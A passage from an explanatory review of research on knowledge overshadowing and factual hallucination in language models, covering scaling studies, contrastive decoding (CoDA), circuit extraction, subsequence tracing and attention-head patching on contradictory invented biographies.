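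This exchange rate applies to topics, and a single fact may be harder to recover. A topic with 100 times fewer papers has fewer facts to learn, but each paper does not necessarily appear 100 times less often in the training data. The models also chose which references to give, so they could favour the ones they recall most reliably.

Models are still far from high accuracy on very rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on the rural topic. Their published constants give about 33 trillion, but both figures extrapolate far beyond the size of the models used in the fit.

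### Can larger models recall more and overshadow more?

Larger models also recalled more in an earlier study cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of size in the BLOOM family, and size explained 98% of the variance. This is compatible with the overshadowing law because the two results use different measures. Recall is how often a model answers the rare question correctly. The relative hallucination rate, R, counts only one kind of wrong answer and divides it by the model's success on the frequent question. Both can rise together, as in this invented example.

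| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare question, correct answer | 10% | 50% |
| Rare question, frequent answer | 20% | 45% |
| Rare question, any other answer | 70% | 5% |
| Frequent question, correct answer | 50% | 90% |
| R | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The large model is much better on the rare question, yet its R is higher because it has stopped making random errors and now mostly confuses the two facts. R can't keep rising as models improve. If a model answers both questions correctly 90% of the time, at most 10% of its answers to the rare question can be the answer to the frequent one, so R is at most 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11.

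Smith and colleagues did not count how often the details in a wrong reference came from a more famous paper, so their results do not show whether overshadowing rose or fell with model size.

The two studies may also test different kinds of fact. In the overshadowing experiments, every model trained on the rare statement many times, whereas a model trained on ordinary text may never have stored a rare fact. Larger models could store more rare facts without getting any better at recalling them when a more common fact competes.

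Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, argue that most rare facts are missing from language models. They tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking each question eight times. The share of facts known in Arabic nearly doubled, from 6.5% with the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 model to 12.9% with the 31-billion-weight one, but at least 80% remained unknown in both Arabic and English. For 91–98% of the facts they classed as unknown, the correct answer never appeared in eight attempts. This is limited evidence that the facts are missing, because a suppressed answer with a probability of 1% would fail to appear in eight attempts 92% of the time.

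Calderon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for frontier models, which had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but had much more trouble recalling the rare ones. Their test of encoding gave the models a much stronger cue than a bare question. The two studies also tested different facts and models, so both findings could be right. As models grow, they may first fill gaps in their knowledge, leaving retrieval as the main problem, with overshadowing as one possible cause.

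*LMEnt* trained smaller models, with 170 million to 1 billion weights, on Wikipedia and labelled the people, places and other entities in every passage. Larger models were better at recalling facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size had little effect on recall of rarer facts. This is compatible with Smith and colleagues' curve, which is nearly flat for models this small.

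*LMEnt* also tracked facts between checkpoints of the largest model. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times between checkpoints, and forgot (stopped answering correctly) 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Rarity cannot explain those losses. Competition with other facts might, but the counts don't show which wrong answers replaced the right ones.

Differences in training data could also reconcile the results. The law's size comparison trained models on many passes through small artificial datasets. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that a model can store about two bits per weight, which gives 320 million bits for the smallest model in that comparison. The stated design of the artificial dataset implies at most about 119,000 sentences. Even if each sentence had its own random one-token answer, the answers would take about 16 bits each, or less than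 1% of that capacity in total. Extra size could therefore add little useful storage but still change how quickly a model learns the frequent pattern. In the Pythia experiments by Huang and colleagues, larger models began overshadowing earlier and recovered sooner, so the effect of size depended on when training stopped.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of model size under realistic conditions. (Jing Huang led this study, and Haoming Huang led the Pythia one.) The researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two invented tasks at controlled rates. One task was comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was adding numbers in a code. Larger models learned the tasks when the examples appeared less often, and this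 also held on examples they had not seen.

The researchers attribute this to retention. In a small model, updates from common text overwrite what the model has just learned from a rare example. A larger model can learn the common text well enough that updates from it become weak, so the model retains what it learned from the rare example until the next one arrives. When the researchers grouped the same number of examples into widely spaced bursts, the models learned less. They also compared the updates from common text with the direction that would improve the rare task. In the model with 20 million weights, the two often overlapped (average cosine similarity 0.10, with large swings), but in the model with 1 billion weights they were almost perpendicular.

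This contradicts the law's explanation that larger models compress rare knowledge into common patterns. It does not refute the law itself, because the inserted tasks had no frequent counterparts that shared most of their words. The signal-to-noise account also leaves out such counterparts. Its noise comes from many nearly random directions, but a film and a play with the same title may have similar directions, and not by chance, so adding dimensions would not necessarily separate them.

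### An explanation without competition

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that hallucinations can arise even if facts never interfere. They turn a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. They then test the classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and prove that:

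error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the miscalibration at the threshold: the gap between the probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, so a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones must generate errors.

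Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person to a date. A model cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training data, so its error rate depends on how many are missing. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once gives an estimate, because many one-off facts suggest that many others did not appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. This lower bound does not depend on model size or competition between facts.

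Kalai and colleagues also explain why models guess when they could decline. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only improve a model's score. Smith and colleagues' prompt also encouraged guessing, because it required ten references and no commentary.

Guessing and overshadowing should produce different patterns of wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates, as expected from guessing. Overshadowing should produce the same competing answer repeatedly. But guesses can also favour common answers, as when Qwen3 8B often answered "Smith", so a fair test also needs a similar question with no competing answer.

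Missing facts cannot explain the errors in the controlled overshadowing experiments, because the models had trained on every question in the test and made more errors as the competing answer became more common. Kalai and colleagues' theory can attribute such errors to poor models. Their example is a program that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words beginning with "He", its prediction is the same, so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Like an overshadowed model, the program fails to use the word that matters, but in this case a better model removes the error.

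### An experiment that could decide

Smith and colleagues call for pretraining experiments that vary a fact's frequency independently of model size. To settle the dispute over overshadowing, the experiments would also have to vary how common the competing fact is. Researchers could insert invented facts into ordinary text and train models of several sizes on it. Each rare fact would appear equally often in every version of the data, but one version would have no competing fact, and in others the competing fact would be 10 or 100 times as common as the rare one. Throughout training, the researchers would record the probabilities of the correct answer, the competing answer and all other answers.

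The key measurement is how much recall of the rare fact drops when the competitor is present. If the drop grows with model size, larger models are more vulnerable to overshadowing. If it shrinks while recall improves, the law's size trend probably comes from the small datasets and training schedule behind it. If the competitor makes no difference at any size, missing or weakly learned facts would explain the errors without overshadowing.

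## Detecting and recovering a drowned-out fact

When a model answers "Tomas Verl" to the question about the play, training may never have stored the link between Ilse Maren and the play, or the weights may hold the link too weakly to determine the answer. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by changing how the model produces its answer without giving it new information. A fact that the weights do not hold can come out this way only by a lucky guess. Two methods from 2025 attempt this recovery, one by changing the rule for choosing the next word and the other by switching off parts of the network.

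### Subtracting the answer to a shortened prompt

Zhang and colleagues call their method CoDA, short for "Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge". Contrastive decoding chooses each token by comparing two sets of probabilities. CoDA gets both sets from the same model, one from the user's prompt and one from a copy of the prompt with a token masked. It is based on the idea that masking a word should hardly change the answer if the model is ignoring it.

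1. Mask one token of the prompt and run the model on both versions.
2. For each version, keep only the candidates for the next token that have at least 1% of the top candidate's probability.
3. For each candidate on both lists, compute d = log p(candidate | full prompt) − log p(candidate | masked prompt).
4. Combine these differences into an indicator of whether the model overshadows the masked token. If it does not, mask the next token instead.
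5. Once the indicator has picked out a token, answer with the candidate that has the highest d, even if another candidate is more probable.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the masked word is "stage" in "Who wrote the music for the stage version of *The Salt Road*?"

| Candidate | Full prompt | "Stage" masked | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Verl | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Ilse Maren | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.10 |

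Ordinary decoding outputs "Verl" because it has the highest probability, 0.60. CoDA outputs "Maren" because the word "stage" tripled Maren's probability and reduced Verl's. The subtraction cancels the effect of the rest of the prompt, including that of the film's fame.

CoDA can help with partial overshadowing but not with complete overshadowing. If "stage" had no effect in the example, both columns would be identical, every d would be 0, and nothing would shift CoDA's choice toward Maren. The recovery step therefore works only if the word has some influence, even though the detection step looks for words with little.

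Choosing the highest d also favours answers whose probability rose by a large factor over answers that are more probable. If a third composer rose from 0.009 to 0.05, d would be 1.71 and CoDA would choose that name over Maren's, although the model gives it a sixth of the probability. This may be why CoDA lowered Llama-2-7B's scores on the general benchmarks HellaSwag and MMLU by 1.8 and 1.5 percentage points. It raised scores on three others by 0.3 to 2.2 points.

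### The sign of the indicator

Step 4 is harder to follow because Zhang and colleagues' interpretation of the indicator conflicts with their formulas. The indicator has two parts. The first is the sum of the negative values of d, which is −0.29 in the example. The second comes from "escaping" candidates, which are on the list for the full prompt but not the masked one. Each adds its log-probability under the full prompt minus the lowest masked log-probability among the candidates with a negative d.

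Zhang and colleagues read a negative total as normal behaviour and a positive total as overshadowing. This reading suits the sum of the negative values of d, since a word that lowers some candidates' probabilities is having an effect. But an escaping candidate also shows that the word has an effect, and it usually pushes the total up. Suppose that masking "stage" removes Maren from the list, and that a third name has a probability of 0.01 with the word and 0.02 without it. The negative values of d sum to −0.98, and Maren adds log(0.30/0.02) = 2.71. The indicator is then +1.73, which counts as overshadowing, even though "stage" raised Maren's probability from almost nothing to 30%.

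In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues explain the second part as a reward that shows whether escaping "wins over the overshadowing effect". On that explanation, a positive total should mean that the model has *not* overshadowed the word. The published version drops the explanation but keeps the formulas and the reading. The mistake may come from the 2024 version of the method, in which Zhang and colleagues treated escaping candidates as a penalty that lowered the overshadowing score. If they later turned the penalty into a reward, they should also have reversed the reading. (The 2024 formula has its own sign problem, as it gives positive scores to the very candidates that should get zero according to the text.)

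The formulas do not show which sign the experiments used. The sign would affect which token CoDA masks, but not the subtraction that follows. Results were fairly stable when Zhang and colleagues used four language-processing tools to select candidate tokens for masking. On questions about event times, accuracy ranged from 63.7 to 67.4%, compared with 65.0% when they tried every token in turn.

The indicator is less convincing as a warning of errors. It predicted hallucinations with an accuracy of 18 to 53%, depending on the test. Asking the models whether they were confident did much worse, at 0 to 5%, but a coin toss would get 50% if the task were simply to predict whether an error will occur. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct. The best was 82%. Llama-2-7B scored 73.8% on questions about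 celebrities, where its hallucination rate was 82.7%. At that rate, giving a warning for every question would score 2 × 0.827 / 1.827, or 91%.

### What CoDA recovers

CoDA's effect on the answers is clearer. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B and counted exact matches, meaning answers identical to the expected one. The table compares CoDA with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and with the best of four other methods in each test.

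| Test | Llama: greedy | Best other | CoDA | Mistral: greedy | Best other | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap: proverbs | 28.8% | 34.7% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 36.8% | 42.5% |
| MemoTrap: translation | 47.5% | 52.6% | 56.2% | 49.4% | 54.6% | 58.6% |
| MemoTrap: hate speech | 9.0% | 13.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 19.0% | 22.0% |
| MemoTrap: science history | 33.4% | 36.7% | 38.9% | 36.7% | 39.0% | 43.7% |
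| NQ-Swap | 8.5% | 19.2% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 19.5% | 27.7% |
| Overshadowing: event times | 41.4% | 53.6% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 51.0% | 61.2% |
| Overshadowing: random tokens | 20.8% | 31.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 34.6% | 49.5% |

CoDA came first in every row. The paper's abstract gives CoDA's largest gains as 13.1% on MemoTrap, 18.3% on NQ-Swap and 27.9% on overshadowing, but these figures are percentage points. The 18.3-point gain on NQ-Swap more than tripled Llama's score.

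The first five rows are only indirect evidence about facts that compete inside the weights. In MemoTrap's proverb task, a model must end a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word, as in the earlier example with "thoughts". In NQ-Swap, the model gets a question and a passage in which a randomly chosen name has replaced the correct answer, and it scores a point for repeating the replacement. In both tasks, the expected answer is in the prompt and the competing one is in memory, so success shows that the model followed its instructions or the passage, not that it recovered a fact from its weights. The natural method to compare with CoDA on these tasks is context-aware decoding, an earlier method that compares a model's output with and without the supplied passage. Zhang and colleagues cite it but did not include it in the comparison.

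In the two overshadowing tests, where both answers come from training, the four other methods had very different results. Sampling several answers and picking the most consistent one lowered Llama's score on random tokens from 20.8% to 16.4%, as one would expect if most of the samples contained the frequent answer. DoLa, which compares the predictions of a model's later layers with those of earlier ones, did best of the four and raised the same score to 31.8%.

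The 2024 method used a similar subtraction, and Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on the relative hallucination rate, R. They report proportional reductions of 11.2 to 39.4%. The largest was for Phi-2 on event times, where R fell 9.1 percentage points, from 23.1 to 14.0%. On random tokens, the method helped less when the frequent answer was more dominant. It lowered Llama-2-7B's rate by 17.8 points at a ratio of 10 to 1 but by 13.5 points at 100 to 1, which fits the idea that stronger overshadowing leaves less of the rare fact's signal to amplify.

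They also tried repeating the rare condition in the prompt. According to the length part of the log-linear law, this should help, because the distinguishing words then make up more of the question. But the repetition raised R in 10 of 19 comparisons. The law describes sentences that keep the same form in training and testing, so it may not apply when a user later changes the wording.

### How researchers extract a knowledge circuit

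CoDA treats the model as a black box, changing the input and comparing the outputs. Huang and colleagues, whose measurements of R during training appear above, also looked for the parts of the network that carry the rare fact, using an approach they call PhantomCircuit.

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. We can treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a small part of this graph that strongly influences how the model performs a task. A knowledge circuit is a circuit involved in producing a fact.

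To extract one, Huang and colleagues start with two prompts that differ only in their distinguishing words. For the Starfire Crystal Engine, one prompt would mention a cold ignition and the other one of the five more common conditions. They run the model on both and record how much each node's output changes. They then score every edge:

score ≈ change in the node's output × effect of that output on M

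M is the logit of the rare answer minus the logit of the frequent one, where a logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Suppose an attention head's output rises by 0.5 when the prompt mentions the cold ignition, and each unit of this output raises M by 0.8. (These numbers are invented, and real outputs are vectors.) The edge's score is the product, 0.4. An edge scores near zero if the node's output doesn't depend on the distinguishing words or doesn't affect the choice between the two answers. Because the effect on M can vary, they average it over a series of steps between the two prompts. Finally, they delete all edges that score close to zero, and the remaining edges form the circuit.

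This procedure estimates the importance of every edge from a few runs of the model, whereas deleting edges one at a time would take a separate run for each.

### Attention during training

Huang and colleagues extracted circuits at successive points in training and measured how much attention the heads gave to the distinguishing token. This token was one of five in their random sequences, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give it 0.2. They therefore counted a head as attentive if it gave the token more than that.

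As overshadowing (R) rose early in training, some attentive heads dropped out of the circuit, and as it fell, others appeared. Average attention to the distinguishing token was also lower when overshadowing was worse.

They examined one circuit of 400 edges, reading off the answer the model would have given if it had stopped after each layer. The frequent answer led until layer 5, where the rare answer overtook it. In that layer, a single head, a5.h1, attended strongly to the distinguishing token and passed the result to the layer's MLP. The rare answer's logit kept rising, while the frequent answer's logit, which had been growing quickly, began to grow more slowly. If rare answers generally emerge this late, that would help explain DoLa's success, since DoLa favours tokens that gain probability in the later layers.

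These results link attention to overshadowing but do not establish that one causes the other. A model that learns an exception has to use the word that marks it, so attention to that word could rise whatever started the learning. The extraction method also favours nodes that respond to the distinguishing words, so finding such nodes in the circuit is less informative than the changes over time. A stronger test would switch off attention head a5.h1 alone and check whether overshadowing returns. Other researchers have used a similar approach, steering single heads to choose between contradictory facts.

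*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence that attention matters, though it studies a different kind of hallucination, in which models begin to give wrong answers after training on unfamiliar facts. That training reduced the models' attention to the key names in a question, while training on facts they already knew strengthened it. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored the attention and reduced the hallucinations. The errors spread more readily between questions with similar wording than between questions with related meanings. This resembles overshadowing, in which shared words connect the rare question to the wrong answer.

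### Recovering an answer by removing connections

Huang and colleagues then used circuits to change a model's answers. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M on their invented facts, then chose questions that it still got wrong while it was recovering from overshadowing. For each question, they searched for the number of edges that gave the highest value of M, removed all other edges and asked the question again.

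The search requires the distinguishing words and the two competing answers as inputs, and Huang and colleagues automated finding these too. They deleted each word of the question in turn and summed the negative values of d, as in CoDA. They took the word with the *most* negative sum as the overshadowed one, whereas Zhang and colleagues read a negative indicator as a sign that there is no problem. Huang and colleagues' rule selects the word whose presence most reduces the probability of the model's usual answers. The example of *The Salt Road* suggests that such a word is a good one to amplify, even though the model does not ignore it.

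The paper gives the results for four questions. Each percentage is the probability of the answer's first token.

| Question about | Frequent answer: full model → circuit | Rare answer: full model → circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A "Chrono-Filter" | 73.7% → 15.0% | 20.4% → 32.2% |
| "Psionic wave emitters" | 37.2% → 3.8% | 17.7% → 46.3% |
| An "Ectoplasmic Conduit" | 49.3% → 28.0% | 2.4% → 47.2% |
| A "Shard Relic" | 91.9% → 2.1% | 6.7% → 51.0% |

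The paper swaps the full model's and the circuit's predictions for the Chrono-Filter, which makes it look as if removing edges worsens the answer. The listed values of M, −1.283 for the full model and 0.764 for the circuit, match the logits only if the two columns are switched back. The table above corrects this.

In all four cases, the rare answer moved into first place, in one case from fifth. Removing connections adds no information, so the remaining ones must have been enough to produce it. But the search selected those connections because they favoured the rare answer over its rival, and among thousands of possible circuits, there might also be one that favours a wrong answer. In the Ectoplasmic Conduit example, the full model gave 33.1% to a token that was neither the frequent answer nor the rare one. If the same search could move that token into first place just as easily, its success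 with the rare answer would be weak evidence of what the model had learned. Huang and colleagues do not report testing this, or how often the method fails.

The circuits can also promote other answers. For the Shard Relic, a token that was not among the full model's top five rose to 35.2%. Each circuit is tailored to a single question, so the method can be used to examine a model but not yet to repair one. Huang and colleagues list the lack of both a general method and a full evaluation among the limitations.

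### Tracing the words behind a wrong answer

Neither method explains which parts of a prompt produce the wrong answer in the first place. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, approach this through subsequences, which are sets of tokens that appear in a given order but not necessarily side by side. "Salt … Road" and "stage … Salt … Road" are both subsequences of the question about the play. The association between a subsequence s and an output o is:

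Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o | s is in the prompt) / P(o) ]

The association between a subsequence s and an output is positive if the output is more likely than usual when the prompt contains s. If the subsequences act independently, an output's log-probability is its usual log-probability plus its associations with all the subsequences in the prompt. A model hallucinates when this total is higher for a false output than for the true one.

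Sun and colleagues say overshadowing occurs when one association with the false answer is far stronger than any association with the true answer. In the example, "Salt … Road" is so strongly associated with Verl that the weaker association between "stage … Salt … Road" and Maren cannot outweigh it. If the associations with the two answers are about equally strong, the answer depends on chance. If all the associations are close to zero, the model has learned nothing useful and guesses. These categories are similar to the four histories of a wrong answer described at the start.

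In their formula, removing "stage" from the prompt removes every subsequence that contains it and leaves the others in place. When CoDA subtracts one log-probability from the other, each name's usual frequency and the associations that don't involve "stage" cancel out, so only the associations that depend on "stage" remain. This discards the film's influence, but also any useful evidence in the rest of the question.

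In a simplified model of training, Sun and colleagues prove that the training signal for an association is at most proportional to the frequency of the subsequence, multiplied by the gap between the language model's predictions and the training data. A rare subsequence therefore produces only a small signal even when the prediction is badly wrong, which may explain why the weaker association stays weak. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' account, in which frequent statements dominate early training.

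To find the words behind a particular hallucination, Sun and colleagues create 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They record which variants still produce the false output, then build up the subsequence most strongly associated with it, one token at a time. To test this subsequence, they keep it, fill the rest of the prompt with other text or random tokens, and count how often the false output returns.

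With subsequences half the length of the original prompt, the false output returned 46.5% of the time for a 70-billion-weight Llama model and 42.5% for OLMo-7B. With the best standard methods for scoring the importance of individual words, it returned 19.8% and 27.5% of the time, respectively. In one example, GPT-4o received a link to a scientific preprint and instead described a well-known paper about the Adam optimisation method. Fragments of the link were enough to make it describe the Adam paper again, even when the rest of the prompt was nonsense.

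The traced associations also had support in OLMo's training data, which are public. This is better evidence than the word counts for female scientists and male nurses that frequent patterns cause false answers, because the researchers first identified the trigger by experiment. But tracing starts from the false answer, so it does not show whether the model had stored the true one.

### Storage and retrieval

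The best evidence that the weights still hold a drowned-out fact is CoDA's score on random tokens. The answer is drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and does not appear in the prompt, so a guess would almost never be right. CoDA raised the share of correct answers from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral. For at least a quarter of the questions, then, the weights held the association even though ordinary decoding produced something else. The gain on event times is weaker evidence because there are far fewer plausible years than tokens.

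CoDA still failed on about half of the random-token questions. For each failure, the fact may be missing from the model, CoDA may have masked the wrong token, or the fact's probability may be less than 1% of the leading candidate's, so low that CoDA excludes it.

The overshadowing experiments trained models on each rare statement dozens of times, so it is not surprising that the models stored many of them. The experiments don't show how often models trained on ordinary text retain rare facts. Changing the decoding cannot recover a fact that the model never stored. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared ways of correcting several types of hallucination, including confabulations, which it attributes to missing knowledge. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations. Methods that worked on the model's internal states or its choice of words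 detected many of them but corrected almost none. The paper leaves open the possibility that the few they did correct involved facts that the model had stored but that no prompt could bring out.

Models can fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts in their test, but could not recall 11–12% of the test facts even when they reasoned first. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors involved facts it had encoded. Overshadowing may explain some of these failures, but the test did not record whether a more frequent answer had replaced the right one.

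For unlearning, a wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a fact. A researcher who tested Llama on the random tokens with greedy decoding alone would conclude that it lacked 79% of the rare facts. Changing the last step of decoding, without further training, lowers that figure to 53%.

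## Models trained on contradictory biographies

Pham and colleagues trained models on pairs of biographies that name different universities or employers for the same invented person, then looked for the parts of each model that determine its answer. A question about one of these contradictions contains no word that shows which answer applies, unlike the questions in the overshadowing experiments.

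### Two biographies for one person

The SynWikiBio dataset describes 2,000 invented people. Half have one biography each, and the other half have two that disagree about either the university or the employer. For example, Niels Cavalli studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and finance at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The researchers made up names like Ukopnwm from random letters and discarded any that appeared in an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, so the names could not have been in the models' earlier training data. Each of these names also starts with a different token, so the first token of an answer shows which biography it matches.

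For real subjects, Pham and colleagues used DynamicQA, a dataset of facts that are fixed, change over time or are open to dispute. Its designers expected changing and disputed facts to leave contradictory traces in a model's weights. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the designers measured these traces by semantic entropy, which is high when a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. Pham and colleagues selected 2,000 passages and made half of them contradictory by replacing the answer with a false one supplied in the dataset, rather than relying on natural conflicts.

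The experiments used GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, which have between 1.2 and 4 billion weights. Each model had a conflicted version, trained on all the data, and a clean version, trained on the same data without the contradicting texts.

The models trained on contradictory biographies learned both versions. When asked about Cavalli and the others in five different phrasings, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and in the other models both averages were between 0.34 and 0.40. The probabilities of the two answers to a question differed by about 0.27 on average in GPT-2 XL, so it usually favored one answer, but it favored each biography about equally often. The preferred answer changed with the phrasing in 49% of the conflicts for GPT-2 XL and 65 to 69% for the other models.

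### Three ways to look inside

The first tool, the logit lens, shows what a model would answer if it stopped after a given layer, much as Huang and colleagues did with their circuit. It applies the model's final step to the vector that the layer passes on, which gives probabilities for the next token. It can show at which layer an answer emerges, but not which components caused it.

Activation patching tests whether the output of an attention layer causes the model's answer. The researchers run the model on a prompt about someone whose only biography names the University of Ukopnwm, and record the layer's output. They then run the model on the question about Cavalli, replacing the same layer's output with the recorded one. If the answer changes from Ohfgrgr to Ukopnwm, that layer's output is enough to determine the answer. But the recorded output also contains information about the other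 person, which may affect the result.

Cross-model patching avoids this by recording the clean model's output for Cavalli's own question. It tests what would happen if one part of the conflicted model behaved as though the contradiction had never been in the training data. For DynamicQA, the researchers used only this kind of patching, because it is hard to find a second real subject with the same answer and no conflict.

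### The last layers

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to measure entropy at each layer. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on one token and high when it spreads it across many. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers numbered from 0, the entropy of the clean and conflicted versions fell together until layer 40. After that, the clean version's entropy kept falling towards 0, while the conflicted version's rose towards 1. If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of two equally likely answers. The other three models showed the same overall pattern.

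The researchers conclude that the model settles on a prediction early and that the contradiction affects it only in the last layers. But entropy does not show which token is most likely, so both versions could instead be settling early on something they have in common and retrieving the name of the university only at the end.

Patching supports the importance of the late layers, since the most influential attention layer in every model was among the last few. For invented people, patching that layer from the clean model switched the answer in 21% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59 to 67% for the other models. For real subjects, the rates were 14% for GPT-2 XL and 27 to 43% for the others. These figures count only the questions that the model had first answered with the contradicting text's version, about 500 per model.

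### Amplifying and silencing heads

Attention heads within the same layer may promote different answers. For each question, Pham and colleagues calculated how much each head directly raised the logit of each answer, then selected the top 30 heads for each answer. They then tried to switch the model's answer by silencing or patching the heads that promoted it, or by amplifying the heads that promoted the other answer.

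For amplification they used JUICE ("Just Run Twice"), which Li and colleagues had developed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* to make a model favour either its prompt or its memory. The first run records the outputs of the selected heads, and the second run adds enlarged copies of them. JUICE records the outputs first because later heads respond to earlier ones, so several changes made at once can work against each other. In one test, switching off the best single head raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14.

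The table shows how often amplifying or silencing heads switched the answer. "Exclusive" heads are those left after removing any that strongly supported both answers.

| Model | Amplify 30: invented | Amplify 30: real | Silence 30: invented | Silence 30: real | Silence exclusive: invented | Silence exclusive: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 78% | 65% | 43% | 67% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92% | 57% | 43% | 46% | 84% | 41% |
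| OPT-2.7B | 99% | 68% | 48% | 52% | 99% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 48% | 43% | 33% | 82% | 20% |

For invented people, silencing fewer heads often worked better. In OPT-2.7B, silencing all 30 heads switched the answer about half the time, while silencing only the exclusive heads switched it almost every time, probably because some of the 30 also supported the answer meant to replace it. For real subjects, silencing only the exclusive heads worked no better than silencing all of them, and in Qwen3-4B it worked much worse.

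Exclusive heads were also rarer for real subjects. Depending on the model, an average of 7 to 14 remained per question about an invented person, and 5 to 11 per question about a real subject. Pham and colleagues suggest that the competing facts were less separate for real subjects because their names had already appeared in many contexts before the experiment. The scoring may also explain part of the gap in success rates, because an answer about an invented person needed only the right first token, while an answer about a real subject had to match in full.

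The high success rates for amplification warrant some caution. The researchers chose heads because they raised the logit of the desired answer, then multiplied their effect by five, so some success was almost guaranteed. A useful control would apply the same procedure to a university that neither biography mentions. If the model produced that name just as often, the success rates would be weak evidence about stored facts. The paper does include a control for patching, in which randomly chosen heads switched fewer answers than the selected ones.

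### No general conflict resolver

Pham and colleagues tested whether the same few heads settle every contradiction, whatever the subject. They collected the heads that ranked in the top 30 in at least half of the conflicts, which gave between 5 heads (GPT-2 XL) and 27 (Llama). Patching these heads from the clean model switched 5 to 52% of answers about invented people and 3 to 29% of those about real subjects. When they chose the heads separately for each question, the rates were 68 to 98% and 35 to 61%, respectively.

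Pham and colleagues conclude that a universal circuit is unlikely. In their account, separate pathways retrieve the two facts, and the answer depends on which pathway the prompt activates more strongly. That would explain why rewording a question can change the answer. However, 24 shared heads in Qwen3-4B switched 52% of the synthetic answers. These heads may carry university and company names for everybody, whether or not the facts conflict, and the experiment cannot distinguish that role from resolving contradictions. They also describe their search as coarse and note that better methods might still find a shared circuit.

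The interventions covered only attention heads, although earlier work links the MLPs to factual recall. If MLPs store the facts, the heads may only pass them along. The conflicts also came from 20 or 40 passes through a small dataset after ordinary training had ended. Contradictions learned from scattered web pages during pretraining may have a different structure.

### Formal and careful texts

The two biographies in SynWikiBio look alike, so neither has an obvious advantage, but contradictory texts on the web differ in style, reliability, number and age. Jiahuan Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of style in *Formality is Favored* by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the two sets disagreed on everything but the name. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability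 to the first style's version of a fact, so 50% means no preference.

| Comparison | First version preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper vs. novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report vs. novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper vs. social media | 60.7% |
| Correct vs. poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report vs. social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper vs. scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media vs. novel | 50.2% |

The model moderately favoured formal and well-spelled texts, choosing the less formal version about 40% of the time. The preference varied widely between facts. The model chose newspapers over novels for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. Similarity between the training text and the question does not explain the preference, because the model still chose newspapers 65% of the time when the test sentences imitated a novel. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media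 grew with model size.

Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features go with claims that other texts support. To test this, they attributed contradictory biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, additional texts without a named source backed one group's version. The researchers then tested the model on other people, for whom it had seen only one biography from each group. The model showed almost no preference when the additional texts had supported both groups equally, but when most had supported one group, it favoured that group's claims about these people too.

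When the same procedure gave the two styles equal support, the preference for newspapers over novels disappeared, and when it favored novels 9 to 1, the preference reversed. This shows that agreement with other texts can produce such preferences during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not test whether it also produced the original preferences during pretraining, which would require training models from scratch on controlled data.

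### Reliable sources

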